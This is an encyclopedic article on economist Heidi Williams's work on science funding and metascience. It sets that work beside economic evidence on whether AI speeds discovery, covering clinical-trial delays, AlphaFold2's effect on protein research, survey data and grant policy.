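# Heidi Williams on AI and the pace and organization of science

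## Heidi Williams's work and her public statements on AI and science

Heidi Williams (born 1981) is an American economist at Dartmouth College who studies how changes in public policy affect innovation, productivity and economic growth. She also advises government bodies and research funders on how to support science. Her field now overlaps with artificial intelligence because AI systems do part of the work of research, and economists and legislators want to know whether this will speed up discovery, what will happen to research jobs, and what governments should fund. Williams has spent her career studying the institutions that support science in general, including grants, patents, clinical trials, tax credits and the training of young researchers, while other people have done most of the research on AI's effects on science.

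### Career and current posts

Williams studied mathematics at Dartmouth and development economics at Oxford, then received a doctorate in economics from Harvard in 2010. Straight out of college, she worked for Michael Kremer, a development economist who later won a Nobel Prize, on what kind of contract would lead drug companies to develop vaccines for low-income countries, where they see little profit. Economists had to develop new theory to answer that question. In the Institute for Progress' podcast series *Metascience 101*, Williams described the job as "use-inspired" research, in which the problem comes from the world and the researcher does whatever basic theory the solution needs. She said the experience convinced her to get a PhD.

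She taught at MIT and then at Stanford, and is now the Orvil E. Dryfoos Professor of Economics and Public Affairs at Dartmouth. She won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2015. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, a Washington research institution. The most recent list of her posts outside Dartmouth is the December 2026 version of Brookings' page *Heidi Williams*.

She and Ben Jones of Northwestern University direct the innovation policy working group at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a nonprofit network of academic economists. Her connection with the bureau goes back to 2010, according to NBER's *Heidi L. Williams*. She is lead editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which publishes surveys and essays that economists outside a specialty can follow. She also works on contract as a research adviser to the Congressional Budget Office, the agency that estimates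 for Congress what bills would cost. The office's work bears on science policy. Williams pointed out in *Metascience 101* that its staff have to estimate the budget effects of nearly every piece of legislation, so they need answers to questions that academic economists also study, such as how high-skilled immigration affects productivity.

Biographies of Williams give different titles for her role at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on innovation policy. The institute hired her as Director of Science Policy while she was still at Stanford (*Heidi Williams Joins IFP as Director of Science Policy*, 2022). The job combined research on the government's role in science with direct work with Congress and the federal science agencies. Williams still used that title on her own website in April 2026, but her newer Brookings profile lists her as a "distinguished metascience fellow"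 at the institute, which is probably her current position. Her website also lists her as co-chair, with the economist Paul Niehaus, of the Science for Progress Initiative at J-PAL, a research center known for randomized evaluations, which assign a policy or tool by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to it.

This is a lot of government and policy work for an academic economist. Williams suggested in *Metascience 101* that such work is unusual because most economists who study innovation teach in business schools, where they spend their days with MBA students and hear about the problems of private firms. If public policy schools had hired the same people, she thinks, the field would probably have asked different questions.

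### The case for paying scientists with public money

Williams starts from a standard argument in economics, that new scientific knowledge is a public good. This means that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and its producer can hardly keep others from using it. Her example is a new drug. A company spends many millions of dollars learning whether a compound is safe, whether it works and how to manufacture it. If rivals could copy the drug from the first day, the company would have to sell it at cost and would never recover that money. Investors expect this, so they put less money into research than society would want.

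Suppose a research project costs *c*, earns *b* for the firm that pays for it, and brings benefits worth *s* to everybody else. The private return compares *b* with *c*, while the social return compares *b* + *s* with *c*. A profit-seeking firm goes ahead only if *b* is greater than *c*, but society gains whenever *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. Firms therefore skip projects for which *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*, even though these are worth doing. In an invented example, research that costs $10 million, returns $8 million to the firm and is worth $30 million to others would lose the firm $2 million but leave the world $28 million better off.

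The usual policies act on different terms. A patent raises *b* by letting the owner charge a higher price for some years. A tax credit lowers *c*. A grant covers some or all of *c* before anyone knows the result. Williams calls this "push" funding, meaning that the government pays for inputs rather than outputs. She argues that no single subsidy is enough. Many basic discoveries made at universities do not qualify for a patent, so grants have to fund that stage. As an idea gets closer to a product, it tends to move into a company, where tax credits and patents replace grants. In her account, economists are still working on the intricate problem of when that shift should happen and which policy suits each stage.

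Williams says the available estimates put private returns to research well below social returns, and she concludes that the country should spend a lot more on research. She did not give a figure in the interview. Her claim is about research as a whole, so it allows for waste in particular areas. Critics of the drug industry complain of "me too" drugs, which differ little from those already on sale and earn their makers more than they are worth to patients. Williams accepts that such cases exist but replies that a market can produce too much research in one area and hardly any in another. She cited her own study, with colleagues, of cancer drugs, which pointed to serious underinvestment in those that take longest to test. She allowed that such numbers may be "very approximate" and valued them mostly for drawing attention to what patients are missing.

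A government that accepts all of this still has to decide whom to fund, for how long and by what procedure, and the public-good argument is little help with those decisions. Two agencies could each spend a billion dollars and get very different amounts of science.

### Metascience

The study of those choices is called metascience, which uses scientific methods to examine how people do and fund science. Roots of Progress' *Metascience*, a collection of talks from a 2025 conference, also uses the word more loosely for a community of people who are setting up new ways to fund, organize and manage research. Williams belongs to both the field and the community. She publishes on the economics of innovation, and she spends time persuading agencies to examine their own programs.

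The two main American science funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, together spend more than $50 billion a year. But Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress who appeared with Williams on the first episode of *Metascience 101*, said that nobody knows in a rigorous way how well any existing method of choosing projects works. He meant both ordinary peer review and its alternatives.

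Williams bases her case for metascience on two precedents. Medical researchers test new drugs, however strongly scientists believe in them, by randomly assigning some patients to the drug and others to a placebo or the standard treatment, then comparing their health. In aid to poor countries, many people once assumed that the poor would waste gifts of money and that charities should give food and other goods instead. Researchers compared the two in randomized trials, and by her account the results made giving cash respectable. She would like science funders to make a similar shift, from arguing about the NIH in general terms to testing specific changes to it.

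The analogy with drug trials is loose because a trial of a grant program may have no agreed outcome comparable to patient survival. Williams raised this objection herself, noting that people cannot agree on what it means to measure high-quality science, and she answers it mainly by choosing narrower questions. She counts interviews, new data collection and studies of past policy changes as metascience, along with experiments. She says the point is to help an organization do its job better, whether or not the work leads to a journal article.

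### Her public record

Williams has written and spoken about science policy for years, in articles, panels and podcasts. The main items, in order of date, are these:

- June 17, 2020. Panel discussion at The Hamilton Project's *How Innovation Can Power Economic Growth* (2020), an event of an economic policy group at Brookings. The other panelists were the economists Lisa Cook and John Van Reenen.
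- August 2022 to September 2023. Five written pieces, which appear with their dates on her author page, the Institute for Progress' *Heidi Williams*. They deal with drug pricing (August 26, 2022), the NIH (May 17, 2023), delays in grant funding (August 28, 2023), the gap between researchers and policymakers (September 11, 2023) and dynamic scoring (September 15, 2023), which means estimating a law's budget cost with its effects on economic growth included.
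- May 18, 2023. Podcast interview, alongside Watney, on *The New Bazaar*, a show from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG). The episode, EIG's *The economics of innovation* (2023), covered the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1970s, recent American industrial policy and the reform of scientific institutions.
- August 2023. Comment article in the journal *Nature* with co-authors, which Dartmouth's *Want to speed up scientific progress?* (2023) summarized as three ways to bring researchers and policymakers closer together.
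- 2023, released in 2024. Three episodes of *Metascience 101*. Williams was a guest on the first, an introduction to the field, and led the conversation on the fifth, about running experiments, and the ninth, about careers. The first came out on September 17, 2024, according to The Macroscience Podcast's *Metascience 101* (2024), and Watney explained in it that the group had recorded the series the year before.
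- By November 2024. Podcast interview with Soumaya Keynes, the Financial Times' *The economics of research and development. With Heidi Williams*, about public and private research funding and what economists can know about its value.
- January 21, 2025. Panel on infrastructure permitting at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Williams (2025) announced it on the social network Bluesky and listed herself among the speakers on the economic effects of permitting changes.

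A search of this record found no statement by Williams about AI. She does not mention the subject in her three *Metascience 101* episodes. It does not appear in the titles of her Institute for Progress pieces or in her Bluesky posts preserved on a mirror site. Those posts run from May 2023 to January 2025 and mostly advertise fellowships, summer schools and new journal issues. The published descriptions of her *New Bazaar* and Financial Times interviews also include no view of hers on AI, but at only a few paragraphs long, they are too short to rule out that she discussed it on air.

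On podcasts that featured Williams, other people brought up AI. In the second episode of *Metascience 101*, which did not include her, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison said that AI developers often justify their work by the scientific discoveries it may bring, such as a cure for cancer. In the ninth, Matt Clancy, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, recommended that young researchers write a good blog to prove their ability, but added that this "may all break down with ChatGPT". The conversation had moved on by the time Williams next spoke, when she advised students to spend time in government. On *The New Bazaar*, the show's introduction mentioned GPT-4 as one of several reasons for optimism about growth.

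Williams's silence on AI in those conversations is weak evidence of her views, because they were usually about something else and AI has changed since. GPT-4 was two months old when the *New Bazaar* episode appeared, and Clancy worried that ChatGPT would make blogs a less reliable signal of talent. By the 2025 conference that Roots of Progress documented, the biologist Seemay Chou was describing AI agents as partners in every part of science, which would process data, propose experiments and even generate hypotheses. Williams could hardly have been considering systems like those in 2023, let alone the ones in use in late 2026.

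Since then AI has become a regular subject at the meetings her colleagues attend. The Metascience 2025 conference held a panel on it on July 1, 2025. NomadIT (2025) lists Clancy and researchers from Google DeepMind and Northwestern among the participants, but not Williams. She is also not among the speakers in the selection of conference talks from Roots of Progress. The closest thing to a statement from her immediate circle is a talk on AI in research and development by Ben Jones, who co-directs the NBER working group with her. He gave it on April 15, 2026 at an event of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which published the transcript as *AI in Research & Development* (2026). The views in it are his own and not necessarily Williams's.

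## Whether AI could speed discovery, and how to measure it

Williams has made no known statement on AI and the speed of research, but she has a well-developed argument about delay in clinical trials. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), the cancer-drug study she cites as evidence of underinvestment, traces the problem to the time that trials take. The paper doesn't discuss AI, but its argument is still relevant to it, because a tool that speeds up only the search for new compounds leaves the trials as slow as before.

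### Effective patent life

An American patent lasts 20 years from the day the company files for it. Drug companies almost always file before they begin trials on patients, since a competitor might otherwise patent the compound first, so part of the 20 years passes during the trials. Effective patent life is the time left on the patent when the drug reaches the market, roughly 20 years minus the length of the trials.

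Budish and colleagues compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011. The first enrolled men whose cancer had spread. The researchers followed them for a median of about a year, and the trial took 3 years. The second enrolled men with localized cancer, who usually live much longer, so the researchers followed them for a median of 9.1 years and the trial took 18 years. If a company filed its patent on the first day of each trial and began selling on the last, it would have 17 years of patent protection left in the first case and 2 in the second. A private company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the long one.

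Patients also prefer treatments to arrive early, so a lack of slow research does not prove that the market has failed. The authors' model separates the two effects. Let *L* be the years from invention to sale and *T* the length of the patent. Let *δ* be the value today of having the drug for one year, starting a year from now, after allowing for interest and the chance that something better replaces it. Leaving out the probability that the drug works, which cancels, the drug's whole useful life is worth *δ*^*L* / (1 − *δ*) years in today's terms. The part under patent is worth (*δ*^*L* − *δ*^*T*) / (1 − *δ*). Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the drug's useful life that the patent covers:

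share under patent = 1 − *δ*^(*T* − *L*)

With an invented *δ* of 0.95, the share is 58 percent for the 3-year trial and 10 percent for the 18-year trial. Delay makes a drug less valuable to everyone, but it hurts the company more. Managers who care too much about the short term would widen the gap. The study could not determine how much of the problem comes from patents and how much from impatience.

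The same arithmetic can illustrate where AI would have to save time, although Williams has not drawn this conclusion. Suppose AI halves the time a company needs to find a promising compound. The company files its patent and starts the trial sooner, but the trial takes just as long, so the effective patent lives are still 17 and 2 years. The world gets both drugs earlier, but the slow one is still a poor investment compared with the fast one. If AI instead cut the long trial from 18 years to 15, the company would have 5 years of protection, and the share under patent would rise from 10 to 23 percent.

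### Evidence from cancer trials

Economists cannot observe drugs that nobody developed, but they can compare the number of trials across groups of cancer patients. Doctors group these patients by organ and by how far the disease has spread, and the survival rate in each group predicts how long a trial will take. Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records and found far more trials for groups with shorter survival.

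| Patients | Five-year survival (approximate) | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Very low | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized | 70% | 6,083 |
| Healthy people, to prevent cancer | Not applicable | 523 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients.

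Other explanations are possible, for instance that early cancers are scientifically harder to treat. Surrogate endpoints, early measures that regulators accept in place of survival, offer a way to test this. In leukemia, doctors can count blood cells and learn fairly quickly whether a drug works. Regulators approved 92 percent of the blood cancer drugs in the sample on such measures, against 53 percent of drugs for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among blood cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should also attract more research among patients who die quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, but the data showed no such difference.

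This shows that shorter trials attract more research, which a sensible government would also want. The evidence that companies are too averse to delay comes from comparing publicly and privately funded trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and privately funded ones by about another 4.4 percent. Public funders paid for nearly all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that ran longer than 20 years. This comparison is weaker than the blood cancer comparison because about half of the registry's trials don't list a sponsor.

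Budish and colleagues asked how much survival from other cancers would have improved between 1973 and 2003 if their trials had been as quick as those for blood cancers. They estimated that five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the total is around 890,000 life-years. Valued at $100,000 per life-year, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. They call the estimate rough. It also overstates the loss from patents and impatience alone, because it includes the ordinary benefit of finishing research sooner.

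Cutting one year from the time to market would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent, according to another estimate in the paper that may be more useful for thinking about AI. AI could shorten that time by helping to find new surrogate endpoints, but somebody would have to check that they are valid. Levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, tend to be higher when prostate cancer is more extensive, yet a drug that lowers PSA may not help patients live longer. An AI system that finds correlations in medical records could easily suggest measures with the same flaw. Ruling that out usually means following patients for years. Researchers identified blood pressure and cholesterol as surrogates for heart disease through the Framingham Heart Study, which ran for decades on federal money.

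The main objection to the patent argument is that the law already compensates for some of the delay. Since 1984, companies have been able to recover half a year of patent life for each year in trials, up to 5 years and with no more than 14 years of protection after approval. In the example, this raises the long trial's protection from 2 years to 7. The short trial's 17 years don't change because they already exceed the 14-year limit. Regulators also grant periods of exclusivity that start on the day of approval, however long the trials took. Exclusivity lasts 5 years for a new type of molecule, 7 for a rare-disease drug and, under a 2010 law, 12 for biologic drugs, which come from living cells. A biologic with an 18-year trial would therefore have 12 protected years instead of 2, which removes much of the problem for such drugs. The trial data end in 2011, too early to show how companies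 responded to the 2010 law. Budish and colleagues think the extensions go in the right direction but not far enough, since their model implies that drugs with long trials should get more years of protection on the market than drugs with short ones.

### The disagreement about AI and growth

A slow trial can be a bottleneck, the slowest necessary stage of a process, which limits the gain from speeding up the other stages. Economists' forecasts for AI depend heavily on how many bottlenecks they expect. Central banks are also interested in this question. The San Francisco Fed, which hosted Ben Jones's talk, uses its work on AI and productivity to inform monetary policy.

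Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, begin with two economists whose views of AI's effect on growth seem far apart. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise American GDP by at most 0.90 percent in total over ten years. The same year, Chad Jones of Stanford (not Ben Jones) considered a world in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. He used this scenario, which was not a prediction, to ask how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for such growth.

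Acemoglu and Jones were answering different questions. Acemoglu estimated the gains from machines taking over some of workers' current tasks, and left out changes to science because he thought large ones unlikely within ten years. Jones asked what would happen if machines produced new ideas. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore not evidence that AI will fail to speed up science, because it assumes no large change to science in that period.

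Chad Jones has since become more cautious. In a 2026 model with Christopher Tonetti, automation leaves output only 4 percent above its previous path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. The tasks in the model depend on one another, so the slower ones that people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. In other work, Jones calculated that even unlimited automation of all cognitive labor, about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50 percent. Similarly, if software took over the paperwork that fills a third of a worker's day, the worker could do one and a half times as much of everything else, however fast the software was.

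Agrawal and colleagues apply similar reasoning to research itself, which they divide into four stages. Take a team that wants a drug for a disease caused by a faulty protein:

- **Question:** the team notices that no known molecule attaches to the protein.
- **Idea:** it combines existing knowledge to decide what sort of molecule might work.
- **Design:** it picks specific molecules to try.
- **Testing:** it finds out in the laboratory whether they attach.

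They expect AI to help most where there are too many possibilities for people to search. Thirty existing ideas can form more than a billion combinations (2^30 − 1), and AI trained on past results can suggest which are worth trying. They think AI has so far been most useful in design. They also assume, but do not test, that for roughly the next ten years human judgment will remain necessary where data are scarce.

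In Agrawal and colleagues' model, new knowledge per year equals *ω* × *A* × *S*, where *A* is the stock of existing ideas, *S* the number of scientists and *ω* their productivity. Productivity is the product of four stages, *ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ* (here *δ* stands for testing, not the discount factor above). Because the stages are multiplied, making design ten times as productive makes research as a whole ten times as productive, even with no improvement in testing. The gain would be much smaller if testing were a strict bottleneck. If a project took one year for each of the first three stages and seven for testing, and AI reduced the first three to nothing, a team working on one project at a time would finish only 43 percent more projects. Agrawal and colleagues warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back results for a long time, which fits the second calculation better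 than their own formula.

Agrawal and colleagues also quote the heads of AI companies, who are much more optimistic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues advise discounting such forecasts somewhat, because bold forecasts help these companies raise money. Even if Hassabis is right about design, faster design won't shorten a trial that needs nine years to show a difference in survival.

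### Hours saved and untested hypotheses

The simplest way to check forecasts like these against what happens in laboratories is to ask scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They also analyzed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research.

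Hours saved measure the work that goes into research and reveal little about how much is discovered. Seven hours is 17.5 percent of a 40-hour week, but a scientist who spends them on failed experiments makes no more discoveries. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. Most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI, and the survey had no comparison group of scientists without access to it. The survey is good evidence that scientists find AI useful, but much weaker evidence that science has sped up.

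The survey's question about untested hypotheses comes closer to measuring a bottleneck. About 41 percent of respondents said their backlog had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. We would expect this if AI helps people think of ideas faster than they can test them. However, a longer backlog is useful only if the ideas in it are good, and counting them doesn't measure their quality.

Counting actual discoveries would be better, and in late 2024 a paper by an MIT doctoral student seemed to have done it. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that researchers at a large materials company discovered 44 percent more materials after the firm gave them an AI tool. It described a staggered rollout to more than a thousand scientists and drew a lot of attention because hardly anyone else had evidence of that kind. In May 2025 MIT announced that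 it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research itself. The statistical methods looked sound, but outsiders could not inspect the data, and because the paper had not named the company, they could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place.

### AlphaFold2 and protein research

The best evidence on discoveries comes from research on protein structure, which has a public record. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists need to know a protein's shape to understand what it does or to design a drug for it. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and typically costs $100,000 to $300,000. Laboratories deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can search. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released predicted shapes from AlphaFold2, an AI system it had trained partly on that archive.

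Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, linked 530,495 proteins to the archive to see how laboratories responded. The figures below come from their June draft, which they revised in November. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose deposits rose from 10 to 18 a year for well-predicted proteins and from 10 to 12 for poorly predicted ones. Deposits grew by a factor of 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. The ratio is 1.5, so the estimated effect of the predictions would be a 50 percent increase.

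AlphaFold2 made a prediction for nearly every protein, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Mohnen and Gans measured coverage, the share of each protein that AlphaFold2 predicted with reasonable confidence. They tested whether research on proteins with higher coverage grew more after 2021. They controlled for permanent differences between proteins, changes common to all proteins in a year, and seven pre-existing characteristics, such as length and past publications, that might have affected later growth.

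Total deposits rose by 41 percent for a fully covered protein relative to one with no coverage. Further deposits on proteins that already had a known structure rose by 64 percent. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing the top and bottom quarters is more realistic. That comparison gives increases of 14 percent in total deposits and 21 percent in further deposits. First structures of previously unsolved proteins fell by an estimated 31 percent, but Mohnen and Gans treat this estimate with caution because some of the decline had begun before AlphaFold2.

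Their explanation is that a prediction replaces some experiments and makes others cheaper. If AlphaFold2 has already predicted a protein's basic shape, a laboratory has less reason to work it out and can use the prediction as a starting point for studying how the protein moves or how a drug attaches to it. The deposits fit this account, since structures showing a known protein in a new shape rose by 41 percent, while those with a new type of fold fell by 62 percent.

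The 41 percent is a relative increase, not a rise in the total number of structures biologists solved. The method removes any change common to all proteins, so it would also find an increase if laboratories only moved their effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the overall rate at which researchers determine structures by experiment has hardly changed since the release, which is compatible with the 41 percent estimate. Interpreting Mohnen and Gans's estimate as causal also requires assuming that deposits on proteins with different coverage would have followed similar trends without AlphaFold2, which no one can fully test. In the raw counts, total deposits grew most for poorly covered proteins, which Mohnen and Gans attribute partly to better electron microscopes.

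Whether AlphaFold2 has drawn scientists toward unfamiliar proteins or away from them is harder to settle. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found a strong association between using AlphaFold2 and publishing novel protein structures, and suggested that such tools encourage exploration by making it cheaper and less risky. But scientists who already work on unusual proteins may have more use for predictions, which could explain the association. Mohnen and Gans avoid this problem by following proteins instead of users. Their results suggest that AlphaFold2 has drawn scientists away from unfamiliar proteins, and are probably the better guide for now.

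If they are right, the effect could extend to later AI systems, which will learn from the structures that laboratories deposit today. A laboratory that solves the structure of an unfamiliar protein helps train those systems but gets little of the benefit. The social return on such work is therefore higher than the private return, much as it is for the cancer drugs with long clinical trials that Williams studied.

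## Research jobs, science funders and funding policy

Williams has explained at length how American science pays its young researchers and why the money arrives late, but her known statements do not cover AI's effect on research jobs or funding. She has proposed ways for funders to find out which of their methods work, and agencies could also use the same approaches to study AI.

### Research training and grants

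A new doctoral student in the sciences usually joins one professor's laboratory soon after arriving, and the professor pays the student from an existing grant. Williams described this in the Institute for Progress series *Metascience 101* and contrasted it with economics, where departments fund students centrally and a student can change supervisors at any point. The science student works on the research the grant funds. After the PhD, the student takes one or more postdocs, which are temporary research jobs that often depend on somebody else's grant too.

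Grants and degrees also run for different lengths of time. If a professor with a four-year grant takes on a student at the start of its second year, the grant ends three years into the student's five-year PhD. Williams said it can take 18 months to get money from the NIH after applying, so even if the first application succeeds, the professor would have to apply for the next grant when the student has been there for only a year and a half.

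Many professorships at medical and public health schools are "soft money" posts, whose holders must raise almost all of their own salary as well as their research costs. Williams's impression is that these scientists feel beholden to what funders want, even though they might have better ideas of their own.

Wages also take up much of the public money. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper that Williams co-wrote, estimate that labor accounts for 54 percent of federal spending on nondefense research. The rest pays for things like equipment, supplies and buildings.

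Under this arrangement, AI could lead to fewer scientists being trained, although Williams has not said so. Professors hire students partly because their laboratories need workers. If AI and robots take over some of the work, professors may hire fewer students, even if the country needs as many trained scientists as before. In November 2025, the White House science office asked for advice on speeding up American science. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended support for automated laboratories, arguing that they would free highly trained scientists from routine experiments and give them more time to develop new hypotheses. It also warned that automation requires standard procedures, while many important discoveries come from pursuing unexpected results. IFP did not address what would happen to students who are paid to do the routine experiments. Its response has no named authors, so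 its proposals should not be credited to Williams.

Fellowships would weaken the link between training and a laboratory's need for workers, because the money goes to the student. Williams favors them for a different reason, their cost. The economist Kyle Myers studied what happens when the NIH invites proposals on a neglected topic, and found that getting established scientists to change direction is very expensive. Williams concluded that offering PhD and postdoc fellowships to people who have not yet chosen a specialty would be much cheaper. As she described it, Myers's result covers only the cost of moving established scientists, not the cost of the fellowships. Her reasoning would also apply to an agency that wanted more biologists trained to work with AI.

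AI might also change the size of research teams. Ben Jones argues that teams have grown because of a "burden of knowledge". As a field advances, each scientist has more to learn, so training takes longer and a project needs more specialists. Williams thinks funding methods have hardly changed in response, and she points out that universities still award tenure to individuals. If AI gives one scientist access to the knowledge of several specialists, teams could shrink again. In the sixth *Metascience 101* episode, Matt Clancy suggested watching for this. He had seen no sign of it by 2023, but noted that nobody had yet trained large language models on science. He was concerned about misuse, since smaller teams would make dangerous research easier to hide, but funders could also use data on team size to decide how large their grants should be.

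### Slow grants and AI-written proposals

Williams's main article on delays, *Funding Delays Are Slowing Scientific Progress* (2023), first appeared in *The Washington Post*. It reports waits of up to 20 months for NIH money, slightly longer than the figure she gave in the podcast, where she said the numbers vary. The waits are long because peer review takes time and agencies often have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. She puts much of the responsibility on Congress, which limits what the agencies may do, and asks it to make three changes.

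First, she would let the NIH make some awards without outside peer review. Staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) can already do this through two programs, RAPID and EAGER, and some of these awards take less than a month. During the pandemic, the privately funded Fast Grants program made decisions within two weeks. Second, she would let the NSF reject weak proposals quickly. The NIH can already do this, and did so with Williams's own first application, but Congress requires the NSF to review every proposal in full. Finally, she wants both agencies to give more of their money to individual scientists instead of specific projects, so the scientists can change course when they find a better idea.

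The pandemic programs prove that funders can pay quickly. They are weaker evidence that quick decisions are good ones, because the article does not compare the resulting research with research from slower programs. One drawback of funding people, which Caleb Watney raised on the podcast, is that the money may go to scientists who are already well known. IFP cites the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people and has supported more than 30 Nobel laureates since 1978. But the institute chooses scientists who are already outstanding, and some would probably have won without its support.

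AI strengthens the case for letting scientists change their research plans. A plan written 20 months before the money arrives may rely on AI tools that are out of date by then, and the grant runs for several more years.

AI could also make quick rejection more useful. Researchers report spending up to 44 percent of their time on grant writing and reporting, according to a survey that IFP cites, so a tool that drafts proposals is attractive to each of them, but it may do less for scientists as a group. If 1,000 scientists each spend four weeks on a proposal and the agency can afford 200 grants, 20 percent of proposals succeed. If AI then halves the writing time and everyone responds by submitting two proposals, they still spend four weeks writing, the success rate per proposal falls to 10 percent, and the reviewers have twice as much to read. Quick rejection would ease the reviewers' load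 only if agency staff can still recognize a weak proposal after AI has polished the prose.

From October 2025 through late March 2026, the NIH approved about 1,900 new and competitive grants, fewer than half the usual number, and it was about $1 billion behind its normal pace, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). The NIH approves most projects for several years but releases the money one year at a time, after a progress report. *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (Scott and Ross, 2026) found that a growing number of these renewals were also late. Williams's reforms would help an agency choose projects faster but would not make it release money for projects it has already chosen.

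### Randomized trials of grant programs

Williams wants funders to test such changes before adopting them widely. That is the purpose of the Science for Progress Initiative, which she and Paul Niehaus lead at J-PAL with money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Futures and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Its questions include how much weight reviewers should give to a scientist's track record and how to keep peer review from stifling unusual ideas. An agency may be open to an experiment only briefly, so the initiative promises to answer urgent proposals from researchers within two weeks.

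One idea that funders could test is the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer push a proposal through even if the rest of the panel disagrees. Averaging the reviewers' scores may work against risky research, which some experts love and others dismiss. IFP suggested that the NIH assign golden tickets to review panels at random. With invented numbers, such a trial could go like this:

1. The NIH takes 100 panels and draws 50 by lottery. In those 50, each reviewer gets a ticket. The other 50 rank proposals as usual.
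2. Every panel has the same budget and funds ten proposals, giving 500 grants in each group. The lottery is between panels because a ticket for one proposal takes money from another proposal in the same panel.
3. Once the panels have finished, the NIH compares the winners, for instance by the share who have never held an NIH grant before.
4. Over the next several years, it compares how novel the resulting papers are and how much other scientists use them.

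Suppose newcomers win 20 percent of the grants in the ordinary panels and 26 percent in the golden ticket panels. The 95 percent margin of error on the 6-point difference is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 500) ≈ 0.052

or about 5.2 points. The true margin would probably be wider, since decisions within a panel tend to resemble one another. Even 1,000 grants would therefore barely be enough to detect a fairly large change. Niehaus warned on the podcast against saving money by running small trials, because people tend to read an unclear result as proof that nothing happened.

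Breakthroughs are much harder to study. If one grant in 1,000 leads to a major discovery and golden tickets double the rate, the trial can expect half a discovery in one group and one in the other. Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy raised this difficulty on the podcast because her organization often backs projects that will probably fail but could have enormous benefits. Williams avoids this problem by preferring narrower questions. For example, the NIH worries that scientists are getting their first grants later in life, and it can see right away whether a new procedure selects more young people. She acknowledged the possible objection that the young applicants might not be as good. But in her view, everyone agrees that science needs some way to bring in new people, so this is useful to measure even though it doesn't establish that the science has improved.

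Funders can also check their selection methods without waiting for careers to unfold. Jim Savage described how Schmidt Futures did this for RISE, a scholarship program for teenagers. His team recruited 16 classrooms in eight countries, asked teachers and classmates who stood out, and then put the students through a mock application. The interviewers' ratings bore little relation to the opinions of people who knew the students, and their mistakes favored students from richer families. They ranked one boy second to last for intelligence, though 80 percent of his class had named him the smartest. RISE now gives interviews much less weight. Classmates can be wrong too, but most funders have never checked their interviews against any other evidence.

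### Whether trials are too slow for AI

A five-year trial of an AI tool would produce results long after scientists had moved on to newer tools. Williams has not discussed this objection, but she has answered the broader complaint that trials of science funding take too long. She suggests choosing outcomes that appear quickly and using surrogates, which are early measures that stand in for later ones, as in her work on cancer drugs. Economists have begun to look for similar measures in other fields, such as test scores that predict wages. Niehaus added that drawing lots costs nothing and that the slow part is measuring outcomes. At GiveDirectly, the charity he co-founded, studies have taken from four weeks to five years.

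These replies work well for some questions about AI. An agency could give half of its panels AI summaries of the proposals and learn in a single round whether the reviewers finish sooner or choose differently. Finding out whether AI leads to better discoveries would be harder, because surrogates depend on how early measures related to later results in the past. If scientists who published more papers also used to make more discoveries, a funder could count papers as an early sign of success. Once AI makes papers easier to write, that relationship may no longer hold, and funders could take years to notice.

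Savage offered another approach from online marketing, the "multi-armed bandit". The funder starts several programs at once and gradually moves money toward those with the best early results, while still trying the others. The funder can then adjust as tools change, but the method relies on the same early measures. For AI systems themselves, IFP recommends that agencies sponsor more competitions like CASP, the protein-structure contest that provided the standard test for AlphaFold. These competitions give fast results, but they measure how well a system performs a task, not whether laboratories that use it discover more.

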